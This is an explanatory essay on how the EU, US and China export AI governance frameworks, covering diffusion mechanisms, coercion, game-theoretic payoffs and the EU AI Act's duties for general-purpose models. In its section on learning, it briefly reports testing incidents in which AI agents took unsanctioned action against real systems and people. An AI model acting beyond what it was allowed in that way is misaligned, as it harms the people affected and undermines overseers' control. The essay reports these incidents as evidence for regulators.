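# Exporting AI governance frameworks to other states, and whose interests it serves

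## What it means to export an AI governance framework

Exporting an AI governance framework means promoting one's own AI rules abroad so that other states adopt them, copy parts of them or set up similar institutions. Governments do this through trade deals, technology sales, training programmes, standards bodies and new international organisations. A jurisdiction with a large market can also count on foreign firms and legislators to follow what it does at home. The European Union, the United States and China are the main exporters, and they promote quite different frameworks.

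Two agreements signed in 2026 illustrate the range. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The founders included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). By November, when China became the first to ratify, there were 38 founding members (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). On 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting AI supply chains (full text in Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026).

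The Shanghai agreement sets up an organisation whose stated aim is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. The San Francisco text is mostly about chips, ports and theft, though its signatories also plan a working group on "pro-innovation policy frameworks". Neither is a code of AI law, but each gives its sponsor a standing forum to argue for one kind of AI policy over another, which is already a modest form of export. It is less clear that signing means choosing a side. Kazakhstan helped found the Shanghai body, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also lists it as a member of Pax Silica, the US-led coalition behind the November declaration.

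### Frontier AI, templates, exporters and recipients

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The cutoff for frontier models is partly a convention. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold in Californian law, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. According to published estimates, only developers in the United States and China had crossed that threshold by July 2026. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada also train general-purpose models, but with less computing power.

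A template is a set of rules, standards or institutional designs that one state offers other states as a model or pressures them to follow. The exporter is the state, or the European Union, that promotes the template. The recipient is the state that adopts it, adapts it or comes under pressure to do so.

Under this definition, a government exports a governance framework whether it persuades others to regulate lightly or heavily. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a US-led statement on AI, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support policies that advance innovation and investment, and they intend to explore jointly exporting their "AI stack" (roughly, the chips, data centres, models and applications that make up an AI industry).

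### Export and diffusion

A state's attempt to promote its rules abroad may fail, and rules can also spread without anyone promoting them. Political scientists call the spread of rules between countries diffusion. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) defines it as what happens when policy decisions in one country depend systematically on earlier choices in other countries. This definition doesn't require an exporter, but it excludes independent choice, where several governments face the same problem and each arrives at the same answer alone.

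Countries with similar AI rules may well have chosen them independently. Two laws may both sort AI systems by risk because one government borrowed from the other, or because there are only so many sensible ways to sort them. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* finds some sorting by risk in the EU, the United States and China, but that is little evidence that the three copied one another.

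*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the public lists that governments keep of their own AI systems, reasonably holds that identifying how a policy spread requires evidence of a relationship among the adopters, such as direct borrowing, technical assistance or shared professional networks. Kenya's AI bill of 2026 meets this standard because its drafters refer to the EU AI Act, as Vellum notes in *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*. But a claim of export also requires evidence that the exporter did something to bring the adoption about. The reference in the bill isn't enough to show this, since a Kenyan senator can read EU law without any prompting from the EU.

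### Adoption in law and adoption in practice

A state adopts foreign rules de jure when it writes them into its own law. Adoption is de facto when companies follow the rules where no law requires them to. The terms come up mostly in debates about the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The standard example, given by Crum (2025) in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil, and companies such as Apple and Google came to apply its standards worldwide. For AI, the usual de jure example is South Korea's AI Basic Act of December 2024, which *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (2025) describes as following models like the EU's.

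Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that people use "Brussels effect" loosely, and he distinguishes four ways EU rules spread beyond the EU. Foreign legislatures may emulate an EU law. Companies may voluntarily apply it to their operations worldwide. EU rules may enter international agreements and technical standards, and through them national law. Finally, an EU law may apply directly to companies outside the EU. The AI Act does so when the results of a foreign company's system affect people inside the EU, a feature that *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) compares with the EU's data protection law.

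That last case differs from the others because the foreign state has adopted nothing, and its residents gain no protection unless the company chooses to change the product for them too.

The distinction between law and practice matters for safety because a country may have an AI statute but no regulator able to enforce it. Another may have no statute, while its residents use products that a regulator elsewhere has already made safer. The number of AI laws around the world would therefore be a poor measure of how well people are protected.

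### Four mechanisms of diffusion

Simmons and colleagues wanted to explain why so many countries privatised industries, opened their capital markets and held elections in the late twentieth century. They distinguish four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. All four have turned up in AI policy, though rarely in a pure form.

In coercion, a powerful state changes a weaker state's incentives so that it adopts the policy the powerful state prefers. The powerful state may use force, money or control over information and expertise. Theorists assume that it intends this result, and most also assume that the weaker state would otherwise have resisted. On this account, showing coercion requires identifying who is coercing, establishing that they favour the policy, and finding how they apply pressure.

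The AI example has an unusual target, the EU itself. After Donald Trump's re-election, the US government pushed back hard against European digital regulation. Crum reports that this pressure, together with similar signals from European companies and politicians, led the European Commission to consider pausing the AI Act's implementation. The example includes an actor, a preference and a channel, but the European companies' position complicates it. If part of the target wanted the change anyway, American pressure may only have given it an excuse. Simmons and colleagues mention a similar argument that governments often accept International Monetary Fund (IMF) loans because they want an outsider to impose the conditions.

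In a softer form of coercion, a large state makes a decision for its own reasons that leaves its neighbours little choice but to follow, as when Mexico liberalised after the United States and Canada had agreed on free trade. The large state may not intend to change anyone else's policy at all, so the word "coercion" fits less well.

Competition works without pressure from another government. One state adopts a rule that makes it more attractive to investors or its exports cheaper, and its rivals follow for fear of losing business. Because states compete with their economic equals, a direct competitor's policy matters more than a distant great power's. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) sees something similar in the drafting of the AI Act. Early drafts set strict explainability requirements for high-risk systems. European policymakers and firms worried that rigid disclosure duties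 would hold them back against faster American and Chinese competitors, and the final text permits disclosure only where "strictly necessary". In a 2022 survey that Tran cites, half of AI startups expected the Act to slow innovation in the EU, and 16% were considering halting AI development or moving abroad.

The worry persists. In December 2026, eight large European companies, including the chip-machine maker ASML, called for less stringent rules, as IO+ reported in *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). But companies have good reason to ask for looser rules whatever their rivals' governments do, and a startup that considers moving may never do so. A proper test would be whether the EU loosens its rules because a competitor has loosened its own.

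Learning occurs when one state's experience changes what others believe. In the simplest model, which Simmons and colleagues describe as Bayesian, officials start with an estimate of how likely each policy is to work and revise it as results come in from abroad. Consistent results reduce their uncertainty, but officials may not converge on the truth. In practice, they tend to look at the most conspicuous successes or rely on what their existing contacts tell them.

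Testing of AI models is the natural place to look for states learning from one another. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, published an account of nineteen events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. Any regulator can use that account to revise its view of the risk. The spread of such institutes is weaker evidence of learning. Canada, the EU, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States all had AI governance institutes by February 2025, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). These bodies were then too new to have much record of success for others to learn from.

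Governments may adopt an AI governance framework through emulation, meaning that they do so because their peers or states they admire have done so, or because experts have come to treat the policy as proper, without good evidence that it works. One sign of emulation is that a state adopts a policy it lacks the means to carry out. Simmons and colleagues cite a study which found that many countries ratified international labour treaties on welfare rights, but that ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries.

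According to Stuff (2026), the AI bills of Kenya and Ethiopia both adopt the EU's risk-based approach, and many countries in the region have passed data protection laws without creating or funding the bodies to enforce them. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) makes the same criticism of Bangladesh, Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia. This lack of enforcement capacity is consistent with emulation but doesn't prove it, because a government that wants European customers for its software companies has a commercial reason to copy European law whether or not it can enforce it.

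Of these mechanisms, only coercion in its standard form inherently involves a choice by the exporter. *Policy Diffusion*, a later treatment of the same mechanisms, also separates coercion from the other three, in which governments respond to one another's decisions. Competition, for example, can spread a policy even if the first mover is thinking only of its own economy.

Learning and emulation can also happen unprompted, but an exporter can use them deliberately, for example by training foreign officials and choosing what they are taught. China's president, Xi Jinping, promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). But the recipient may still have made the decisive choice. Latin American governments once sent economics students to the University of Chicago,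 and its graduates were credited with the free-market reforms that followed. Simmons and colleagues point out that those governments may have wanted such reforms before the students left.

This matters for judging whose interests an export serves, because an exporter's motives can explain only what the exporter did. If Ethiopian drafters copied the AI Act on their own initiative, the EU may well benefit, but that benefit is not evidence that the EU planned the copying.

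### What the three main exporters offer

Bradford calls the American model market-driven, the Chinese one state-centred and the European one rights-based. The labels are useful, though the one for Europe is flattering.

| Exporter | Content of the template | Legal form at home |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties that rise with risk, with separate duties for developers of general-purpose models | One regulation, directly binding on companies as well as member states |
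| United States | Rules sector by sector, and resistance to central regulation of AI | Existing federal laws, executive orders and agency guidance, plus state laws that the federal government contests |
| China | State-supervised development, with registration of algorithms, security assessments and labelling of AI-made content | Rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees |

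The American framework is the hardest to define because Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law as of early 2026. The University of Turku's account describes a December 2025 executive order that directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The United States is largely promoting the position that AI should be regulated as little as possible.

An exporter does not necessarily promote abroad what it practises at home. The EU comes closest, since its template is its own statute. China's domestic rules include a duty to register algorithms with a regulator, but its new organisation has broad aims of cooperation and safety, and a country could join it without wanting anything like the Chinese system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a "Delhi model" to those on offer, in which the state builds digital infrastructure as a public good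 and regulates lightly around it. On this view, developing countries will choose among the models more by the cost of adoption than by the quality of the rights they provide. That is plausible, but nobody has yet tested the prediction against a record of AI laws.

### Why frontier AI raises the question

States have long borrowed one another's laws on banking, food and privacy. Frontier AI differs because few states can reach the source of the risk. A model acquires its capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and safety measures the developer chose, but someone can generate it wherever the model is available. The same is true of help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

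Most governments therefore face risks from models built by foreign companies that they can neither license nor tax. Schwab and colleagues call some of these jurisdictions "AI middle powers" because they host no frontier developer but have some say over how companies use the models, through their markets, regional influence or regulatory activity. The term covers the EU, Kenya, Brazil and South Korea, among others. Across twenty such jurisdictions, only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and none outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

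A ready-made template appeals to a government in that position, but it may have less effect there than in the EU. A duty on developers has force in the EU partly because developers want European customers, and the same words in the law of a much smaller market may give a company no reason to change its AI model. Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, concludes that middle powers should concentrate on how AI is used and not regulate developers.

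The exporters start from unequal positions. The United States and China promote rules for frontier models that their own companies sell, while the EU promotes rules for such models when, so far, only foreign companies build them.

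## How to tell the exporter's interest from the recipient's safety

A state whose companies sell frontier models stands to gain different things from spreading its rules than a state that mostly buys such models. But knowing what the exporter gains rarely settles whether the recipient becomes safer, because a government can profit from a rule that also makes foreigners safer, and its selfish plans can fail.

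### What an exporter may gain

The most obvious gain is lower compliance costs for the exporter's own firms, which have already changed their products to satisfy the law at home and save money if other countries ask for the same changes. Spreading the rules can also raise costs for rivals that have so far avoided them. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) gives the example of the EU's emissions trading scheme, which included foreign airlines partly, and openly, to protect the competitiveness of European ones. Václav Klaus, as Czech president, was harsher about European standards in general, calling the talk of universal social rights a disguise for protecting high-cost producers.

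Market share matters more in American thinking. *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, a policy proposal from the research organisation GovAI, urges Washington to finance computing infrastructure abroad, train foreign users and sign trade agreements that encourage reliance on American providers. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) explains that the first country to enter a market for cloud computing or AI software may keep it, because customers find it expensive to switch suppliers.

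Security concerns can lead an exporter to restrict access to AI. In the American debate that Winter-Levy described in late 2024, one camp wanted to keep advanced chips and model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) within a small group of allies. Another wanted to trade access for concessions, and some of its supporters hoped to spread safety and security standards.

Governments and the bodies within them also care about prestige and influence. The European Commission has little power over foreign policy and a small budget, since the whole EU budget is about 1% of the EU's GDP. Bradford observes that regulation is cheap for the Commission because companies and member states bear most of the cost. When its rules spread abroad, the Commission gains influence that its budget could not give it. An exporter may also want to spread its political values. GovAI lists promoting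 democratic values among the benefits of exporting American AI, alongside limiting China's markets.

The remaining interest is lower risk from accidents and misuse abroad. Unlike the others, it usually benefits everyone else as well as the exporter. During the Cold War, the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, devices that help a state keep control of its own nuclear weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites this as a precedent for making a competitor's AI safer for one's own sake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several regions, compares the situation to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on aviation safety.

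That shared interest has limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that safety research may also make AI systems more capable, and that it may help a rival more than oneself. It adds that studying how AI could attack a country's networks may require detailed knowledge of those networks. For reasons like these, RAND suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation with China and stick to topics such as incident reporting and risk management protocols. An exporter that took the same attitude to a recipient would share procedures of this kind but withhold its best tools. Some of the Americans Winter-Levy describes went further and treated safety as a reason to share less technology altogether, on the grounds that a race among four AI powers would leave less room for careful testing than a race between two.

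Several of these interests can motivate the same policy. Bradford describes European environmentalists and companies lobbying together to export EU standards, the environmentalists because they want the protection and the companies because they want foreign competitors to pay for it too.

### Four readings of "serves the exporter"

Someone who complains that a template serves the exporter might mean any of four things.

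The complaint may be about the exporter's **motive**, which governments occasionally publish. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from the US standards agency about its AI testing centre, describes the centre's mission as including guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American dominance of international standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce used nearly the same words for the centre under its earlier name, CAISI. This is unusually direct evidence of motive. Yet the centre also evaluates models for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, so even a published motive can be mixed.

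The EU's motive is harder to establish. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) accuses Europe of "regulatory imperialism", a conscious effort to impose its rules on others, and cites Bradford's article for the phrase, although Bradford was disputing the charge. She argues that the EU wrote most of its rules to build a single market at home and would have written them anyway, so their spread was largely a by-product. But she concedes that once officials notice the spread, they can use it to win over reluctant interests at home, and that the EU's aims may have become more mixed over time.

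Her theory can also be used to infer motive from behaviour. If the EU mainly wants to help its exporting firms, it should spend diplomatic effort on rules for products Europe sells abroad and let the market spread its rules for products Europe buys. Europe buys most of its frontier AI from abroad, so intense EU diplomacy over frontier models would suggest another motive, such as safety or prestige.

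Another reading concerns the template's **design**, meaning whom the text burdens and whose problems it addresses, whatever its drafters had in mind. A third concerns its **effect**, which can have nothing to do with the motive. Bradford notes that competition agencies in developing countries often free-ride on the EU's investigations, because a merger that the EU blocks doesn't happen anywhere. Those countries can benefit whether or not the EU had them in mind.

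The last reading is the most demanding because it compares the template's effect with the recipient's **fallback**, meaning what the recipient would have had without the template. Bradford's closing remarks on welfare show why this comparison matters. The spread of stricter EU rules leaves the world with too much regulation if other countries' rules were already about right, but it could be an improvement if those rules were too lax or nobody enforced them.

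Critics of exporters tend to offer evidence about motive or design, while defenders tend to respond with evidence about effects. Both may be right, but a recipient can judge only from the effects whether it should have refused the framework.

### The sceptical argument

The case against exported frameworks is at its most persuasive when someone puts the pieces together:

1. Exporters promote rules like their own.
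2. Such rules favour the exporter's firms or policies.
3. Recipients face different risks and have different capacities.
4. Recipients cannot refuse or amend the rules at acceptable cost.
5. Therefore, the export serves the exporter rather than the recipient's safety.

Premise 1 holds for the EU's AI Act but less well for China's new international organisation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes an exception in which the US and China profess support for "responsible AI" in international settings while putting off concrete constraints.

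The better objection is that a state's own rules may resemble the ones it recommends for an innocent reason. A government that thinks its rules work will keep them at home and recommend them abroad, and it will know them well enough to explain them. A state that recommended rules it refused to follow would be more suspicious, so premise 1 gives the sceptic little support even where it is true.

The obvious objection to premise 2 is that EU companies must obey EU rules too. Bradford points out that this is one reason other countries struggle to challenge such rules at the World Trade Organization, which prohibits discriminatory rules but does not generally prohibit costly ones. Large European companies have asked for less stringent AI rules, which they would be unlikely to do if the rules favoured them. Foreign firms sometimes benefit too. American multinationals have to meet one EU standard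 instead of 28 national ones (the EU had 28 members at the time). United Technologies, an American company, was the main complainant in the EU's investigation of a merger between two other American companies, GE and Honeywell.

In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli used business surveys from several countries to study the private bodies that write most international product standards. They found that a country's influence in these bodies depends on whether its own standard-setters supply timely information and agree on a single position. The state's economic power did not explain that influence. A technical standard may therefore favour a well-organised country over a more powerful one.

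The sceptic can fairly answer some of this by pointing out that equal duties can produce unequal burdens. A company that already complies at home pays little to comply again abroad, and an exporter with few companies in the regulated business gives up little by treating all companies alike. Whether premise 2 is true therefore depends on the particular rule.

Premise 3 is the best supported. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that institutions in rich countries define AI safety around frontier models and catastrophe. Meanwhile, people in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America face imported surveillance tools, automated over-policing and biometric systems that wrongly exclude them. Countries also differ in their capacity to adopt imported rules. According to *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala*, a country like Guatemala may need to invest heavily in technology and staff to align with EU rules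 on AI.

But countries with different risks can also share some. A country that worries about its police using facial recognition is still vulnerable to an AI-assisted attack on its banks. A template that deals only with such attacks is incomplete but not useless. A shortage of regulatory capacity can also be a reason to borrow a framework. Some developing countries want safer products but lack the resources to regulate for them, and Bradford suggests that they benefit when EU standards change what companies produce worldwide. The sceptic's best reply is that an incomplete template can do harm by crowding out other work. A small regulator that assigns its few staff to duties on frontier developers has fewer left to look into police cameras.

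Premise 4 is the hardest to assess in general, because the consequences of refusing vary so much from state to state. The United States has kept its own rules on many subjects that the EU regulates more strictly. Even where companies follow the EU rule worldwide, a government can keep a different one for purely domestic business. Smaller states can sometimes turn to a rival exporter.

Defenders of exported rules also cite voluntary adoption, which is a weaker defense than it seems. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) argues that compliance with EU rules is no sign of consent. Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe, and regulators have fined it more than €2.5 billion under the General Data Protection Regulation, so it has reasons to comply whether or not it admires European values. Mei and Broyde accuse Bradford of confusing compliance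 with consent. Their criticism concerns her later writing and would not apply to *Exporting Standards*, where she calls the process "reluctant emulation". Meta's case shows that a company has little choice, which is weak evidence about whether governments have one.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Imagine that an exporter presses another state to adopt its own rule, which requires developers to test before release whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. The exporter's companies already run these tests, so the rule gives them an advantage. The recipient is more worried about surveillance, but it cannot realistically refuse. All four premises hold, but the rule may still make people in the recipient state less likely to die in an engineered epidemic.

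The sceptic's conclusion follows only if whatever serves the exporter does not serve the recipient's safety. That assumption is the point in dispute, and it is false when both states share a risk. People often presume that a template helps the recipient because someone designed it with the recipient in mind or because the recipient freely chose it. The sceptic's premises remove only those two reasons, so an exporter who claims to be making others safer ought to produce evidence.

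### Agreeing on the need for a rule but not on which rule

Interests can also coincide in part. The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied such cases in broadcasting, telephone networks, satellites and the radio spectrum in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). Krasner argued that states disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, and that their interests and relative power explained the outcome. He contrasted this with a common explanation of international rules as a remedy for market failure, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each party has a reason to hold back.

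Rules for AI can have the same structure. Two governments that define a serious incident the same way can compare their records, and a developer that faces one testing standard instead of two saves money. Each government may want a common rule but prefer that it be its own. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

| Outcome | Exporter | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| No common rule | 1 | 1 |
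| Exporter's rule | 3 | 2 |
| Recipient's rule | 2 | 3 |
| Harmful template, accepted under threat | 3 | 0.5 |
| Refusal, followed by the penalty | 1 or less | 0 |

If we ignore the threat for now and compare only the first three outcomes, both sides do better with either common rule than with none. Once both have adopted one side's rule, the other side falls from 2 to 1 if it switches alone. Either rule is therefore stable, or an equilibrium in game theory. This is a variant of a standard game, which MathWorld's *Battle of the Sexes* describes as a problem of selecting among equilibria rather than a conflict over whether to cooperate.

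Both sides do worse if they hold out. The game has another equilibrium in which each side chooses at random, insisting on its own rule two-thirds of the time. They then settle on the same rule only four times out of nine, and each gets about 1.67 on average, less than the 2 it would get by accepting the other's rule.

An exporter can avoid the stalemate by fixing its rule first. If everyone believes that it won't budge, the recipient can only choose between payoffs of 2 and 1, and it takes the 2. Bradford describes the EU in similar terms, saying that others know it loses nothing by keeping its standards, so the strictest rule becomes the natural one to converge on. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, recalls that the political scientist Jack Knight used such games to argue that power matters more to the emergence of social rules than most economists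 think.

Judged by motive and design, the exporter is quite possibly serving itself, since it chose the rule that suits it best and gets the larger gain. But the recipient has 2 where it would otherwise have had 1. It can complain that its own rule would have given it 3, but that is a complaint about how the two sides divide the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes exploitation that leaves the victim worse off from cases where both parties gain and the wrong lies in one taking unfair advantage of the other. The payoffs alone don't show whether the exporter did so. That might depend on who paid to develop the rule, or on whether the exporter played on a weakness of the recipient.

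In the case with a threat, the exporter offers a template worth 0.5 to the recipient, which would normally refuse because its fallback is worth 1. The exporter threatens to cut off trade or technology if the recipient refuses. This lowers the fallback to 0, so the recipient accepts. It is 0.5 better off than if it had refused and suffered the penalty, but 0.5 worse off than if the exporter had left it alone.

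Anyone who compares a template with the fallback should therefore do so twice, once with the exporter's penalty for refusing and once without it. The first comparison helps explain why the recipient accepted, and the second shows whether the template left the recipient better off. An exporter that cites only the first is taking credit for sparing the recipient a harm the exporter itself threatened.

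Philosophers have run into the same difficulty in defining coercion. On the usual account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, a threat makes someone worse off than a baseline and an offer does not. A robber who demands a wallet is making a threat, because people normally keep both their wallets and their health. A travel agent who provides a holiday only if the customer pays is making an offer, because people don't normally get holidays for free. The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave has come to expect, but plainly a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat each other.

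Technology sales raise a milder version of the problem. An exporter seems to be making a threat when it proposes to cut off chips that a country already buys, and an offer when it proposes to sell chips that the country never had. If the exporter has restricted sales for years and then proposes to lift the restriction in return for new AI rules, the proposal is an offer compared with the country's recent past. Calling it a threat requires showing that the country had some claim to the chips all along. Alan Wertheimer's version of the test makes this explicit by asking whether a refusal would leave someone worse off than they ought to be. A broken trade commitment might give the country such a claim, but merely wanting to buy the chips would not.

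In the softer kind of coercion, a large state acts for its own reasons and its neighbours have to follow. It makes no threat, but its action leaves them worse off if they refuse. Gruber's *Ruling the World* calls the large state's advantage "go-it-alone power". States may join an arrangement that leaves them worse off than they were before it existed, because the winners can proceed without them and staying outside would now be even worse.

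A penalty for refusing a template does not prove that the template is harmful. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a proposal for an international organisation that would certify whether states meet AI safety standards. To keep their certificates, states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would penalise states that refuse to join, but its purpose is to reduce a risk that everyone shares, and a recipient could gain from joining even if there were no penalty. The penalty does, however, make a state's agreement weaker evidence that it benefits. A government that agrees freely presumably expects to be at least as well off as it would be without the scheme, whereas agreement under threat shows only that it expects to be better off than if it were penalised.

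Payoffs of this kind combine safety with trade, money and diplomatic favour, so a recipient's payoff could rise from 1 to 2 entirely through better market access while its people became no safer. They also treat the recipient as a single party, but a ministry may be delighted with an imported surveillance system that harms the residents it monitors. The safety of the recipient's people therefore needs a separate entry.

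### Five tests

Motives are hard to see and payoffs are harder. Five things that outsiders can observe give some purchase on both.

**Does the exporter bind itself?** An exporter that follows its own template even when it has to give something up probably believes the template does some good. The EU passes this test because its statute binds its own companies and member governments. The test is easy to pass with a template that mainly tells governments to regulate less, since an exporter that already prefers light regulation gives nothing up. An exporter that signs declarations about responsible AI while postponing any duty on its own developers fails, even if its diplomats are sincere.

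**Does the template burden the exporter's own firms?** The extra cost to them matters only relative to the extra cost to everyone else. Their complaints are some evidence of a burden, though companies complain about most regulation. If they lobby their government to spread a rule abroad, that is stronger evidence that the rule favours them. But a rule that favours these firms may still be a good one. If they make the safest models, any sound safety rule will favour them. So this test can detect a commercial interest, but it can't show that the interest conflicts with anyone's safety.

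Judging whether a framework addresses the recipient's risks requires a list of those risks that does not come from the exporter. Local court cases, complaints to regulators and records of AI incidents would help in compiling one. The list can then be used to check which risks the framework covers and whether the recipient has the staff to carry out the relevant parts. *The LLM Mirage*, for example, seems right that rules based on computing power overlook surveillance tools that need little of it. Its claim that computing thresholds shut out local developers is less convincing where the threshold is high, because a high threshold exempts nearly all of them. The claim is more convincing when applied to restrictions on chip sales.

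**Can the recipient amend the template?** If it can, the two sides may settle on a rule between the exporter's preference and the recipient's. The answer can differ for law and for practice. A parliament that copies a foreign statute can delete parts of it, but it can't control how a company redesigns a product to satisfy regulators elsewhere. Where a benefit such as market access depends on adoption, the recipient is truly free to amend only if it keeps the benefit afterwards. It also helps to know whether the recipient took part in drafting the text or received it complete.

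**What happens if the recipient refuses?** A recipient that would only forgo a new benefit has received an offer, but one that would lose something it already had or was entitled to faces a threat, and its agreement is weak evidence that the template is good. This is the most informative test but also the hardest to apply, because governments that expect a penalty may give way before anyone mentions it, and the public record then shows a voluntary adoption. The best evidence comes from states that refused, and from similar states that faced the same template with different amounts to lose.

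## Export through market size: the European Union's AI Act

The EU can export a rule without persuading another government to adopt it. A foreign company that wants European customers has to follow European law, and it may find it cheaper to follow that law everywhere than to run two versions of its business. Whether this happens with the AI Act depends on the part of the Act, because its duties for the most capable models differ a good deal from those for everyday AI products.

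### What the Act requires

The Act prohibits a few practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment, credit assessment, policing and medical devices. For most other systems, the Act requires at most disclosure, such as telling users that they are dealing with a machine.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the separate duties of general-purpose model providers as of November 2026. Since August 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. The OECD gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover.

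The Act's heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could seriously affect public health, safety or fundamental rights across the many products built on them. The Act presumes systemic risk once training uses more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold for a frontier model. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objects, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), that only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model exceeds this threshold. That matters less than it might, since the rule is mainly meant for those developers.

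*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes three linked duties for these providers. They must test their models for dangerous behaviour, document the results so that regulators and other companies can check them, and report serious incidents to the authorities by deadlines that depend on their severity. The main authority is the AI Office, part of the Commission.

The Act states these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way. Signatories adopt a Safety and Security Framework, which Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* says covers models in development as well as those on the market. They must assess at least four risks, listed in the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*: chemical,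 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and reassesses it until it is acceptable. The developer initially judges what is acceptable, so anyone who copies the Code gets a procedure for deciding how safe a model should be rather than a fixed level of safety.

*Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* reports that members of the European Parliament who helped draft the Act told CSIS that a code the G7 published in October 2023 directly inspired some sections. If Japan or Canada now adopts similar provisions, it may not have taken the idea from the EU.

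### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect has five conditions. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and stricter rules than other jurisdictions have. The targets must be "inelastic", meaning that they can't easily escape the rules by moving, and the regulated product or process must be hard to divide between markets. Each condition rules out a way for a company to ignore the rules, avoid them or follow them only in Europe.

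A company that leaves a large market gives up a lot of revenue. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and multinational companies supply much of its AI. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, stress the role of multinationals because a company that sells only in Europe has no foreign products to which it could extend EU rules. Both facts favor the spread of the AI Act's rules, though a developer can still launch a product elsewhere first and bring it to Europe later.

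Regulatory capacity is more doubtful. The AI Office can legally demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. But Marie Iradukunda, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers it under-resourced for these tasks and thinks developers may end up leading the Code's implementation. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, likewise expects the Code's success to depend on political will and the institutional capacity to enforce it. A company that doubts it will face enforcement has little reason to change its products in Europe, let alone elsewhere.

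Strictness matters because a company can use one product everywhere only if the product satisfies everyone's rules. The AI Act is strict about prohibited practices, high-risk systems and systemic-risk models, but it has few rules for other AI. Other countries' rules can also differ without being stricter, so a company that complies fully with the AI Act can still need a second compliance programme. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* describes the Chinese and South Korean rules as distinct systems rather than extra layers on top of the European one. China's rules concentrate on content and labelling, so a company that meets the EU's requirements may still have most of its work to do there. California's law on frontier models also uses a different definition from the EU's of the incidents that developers must report.

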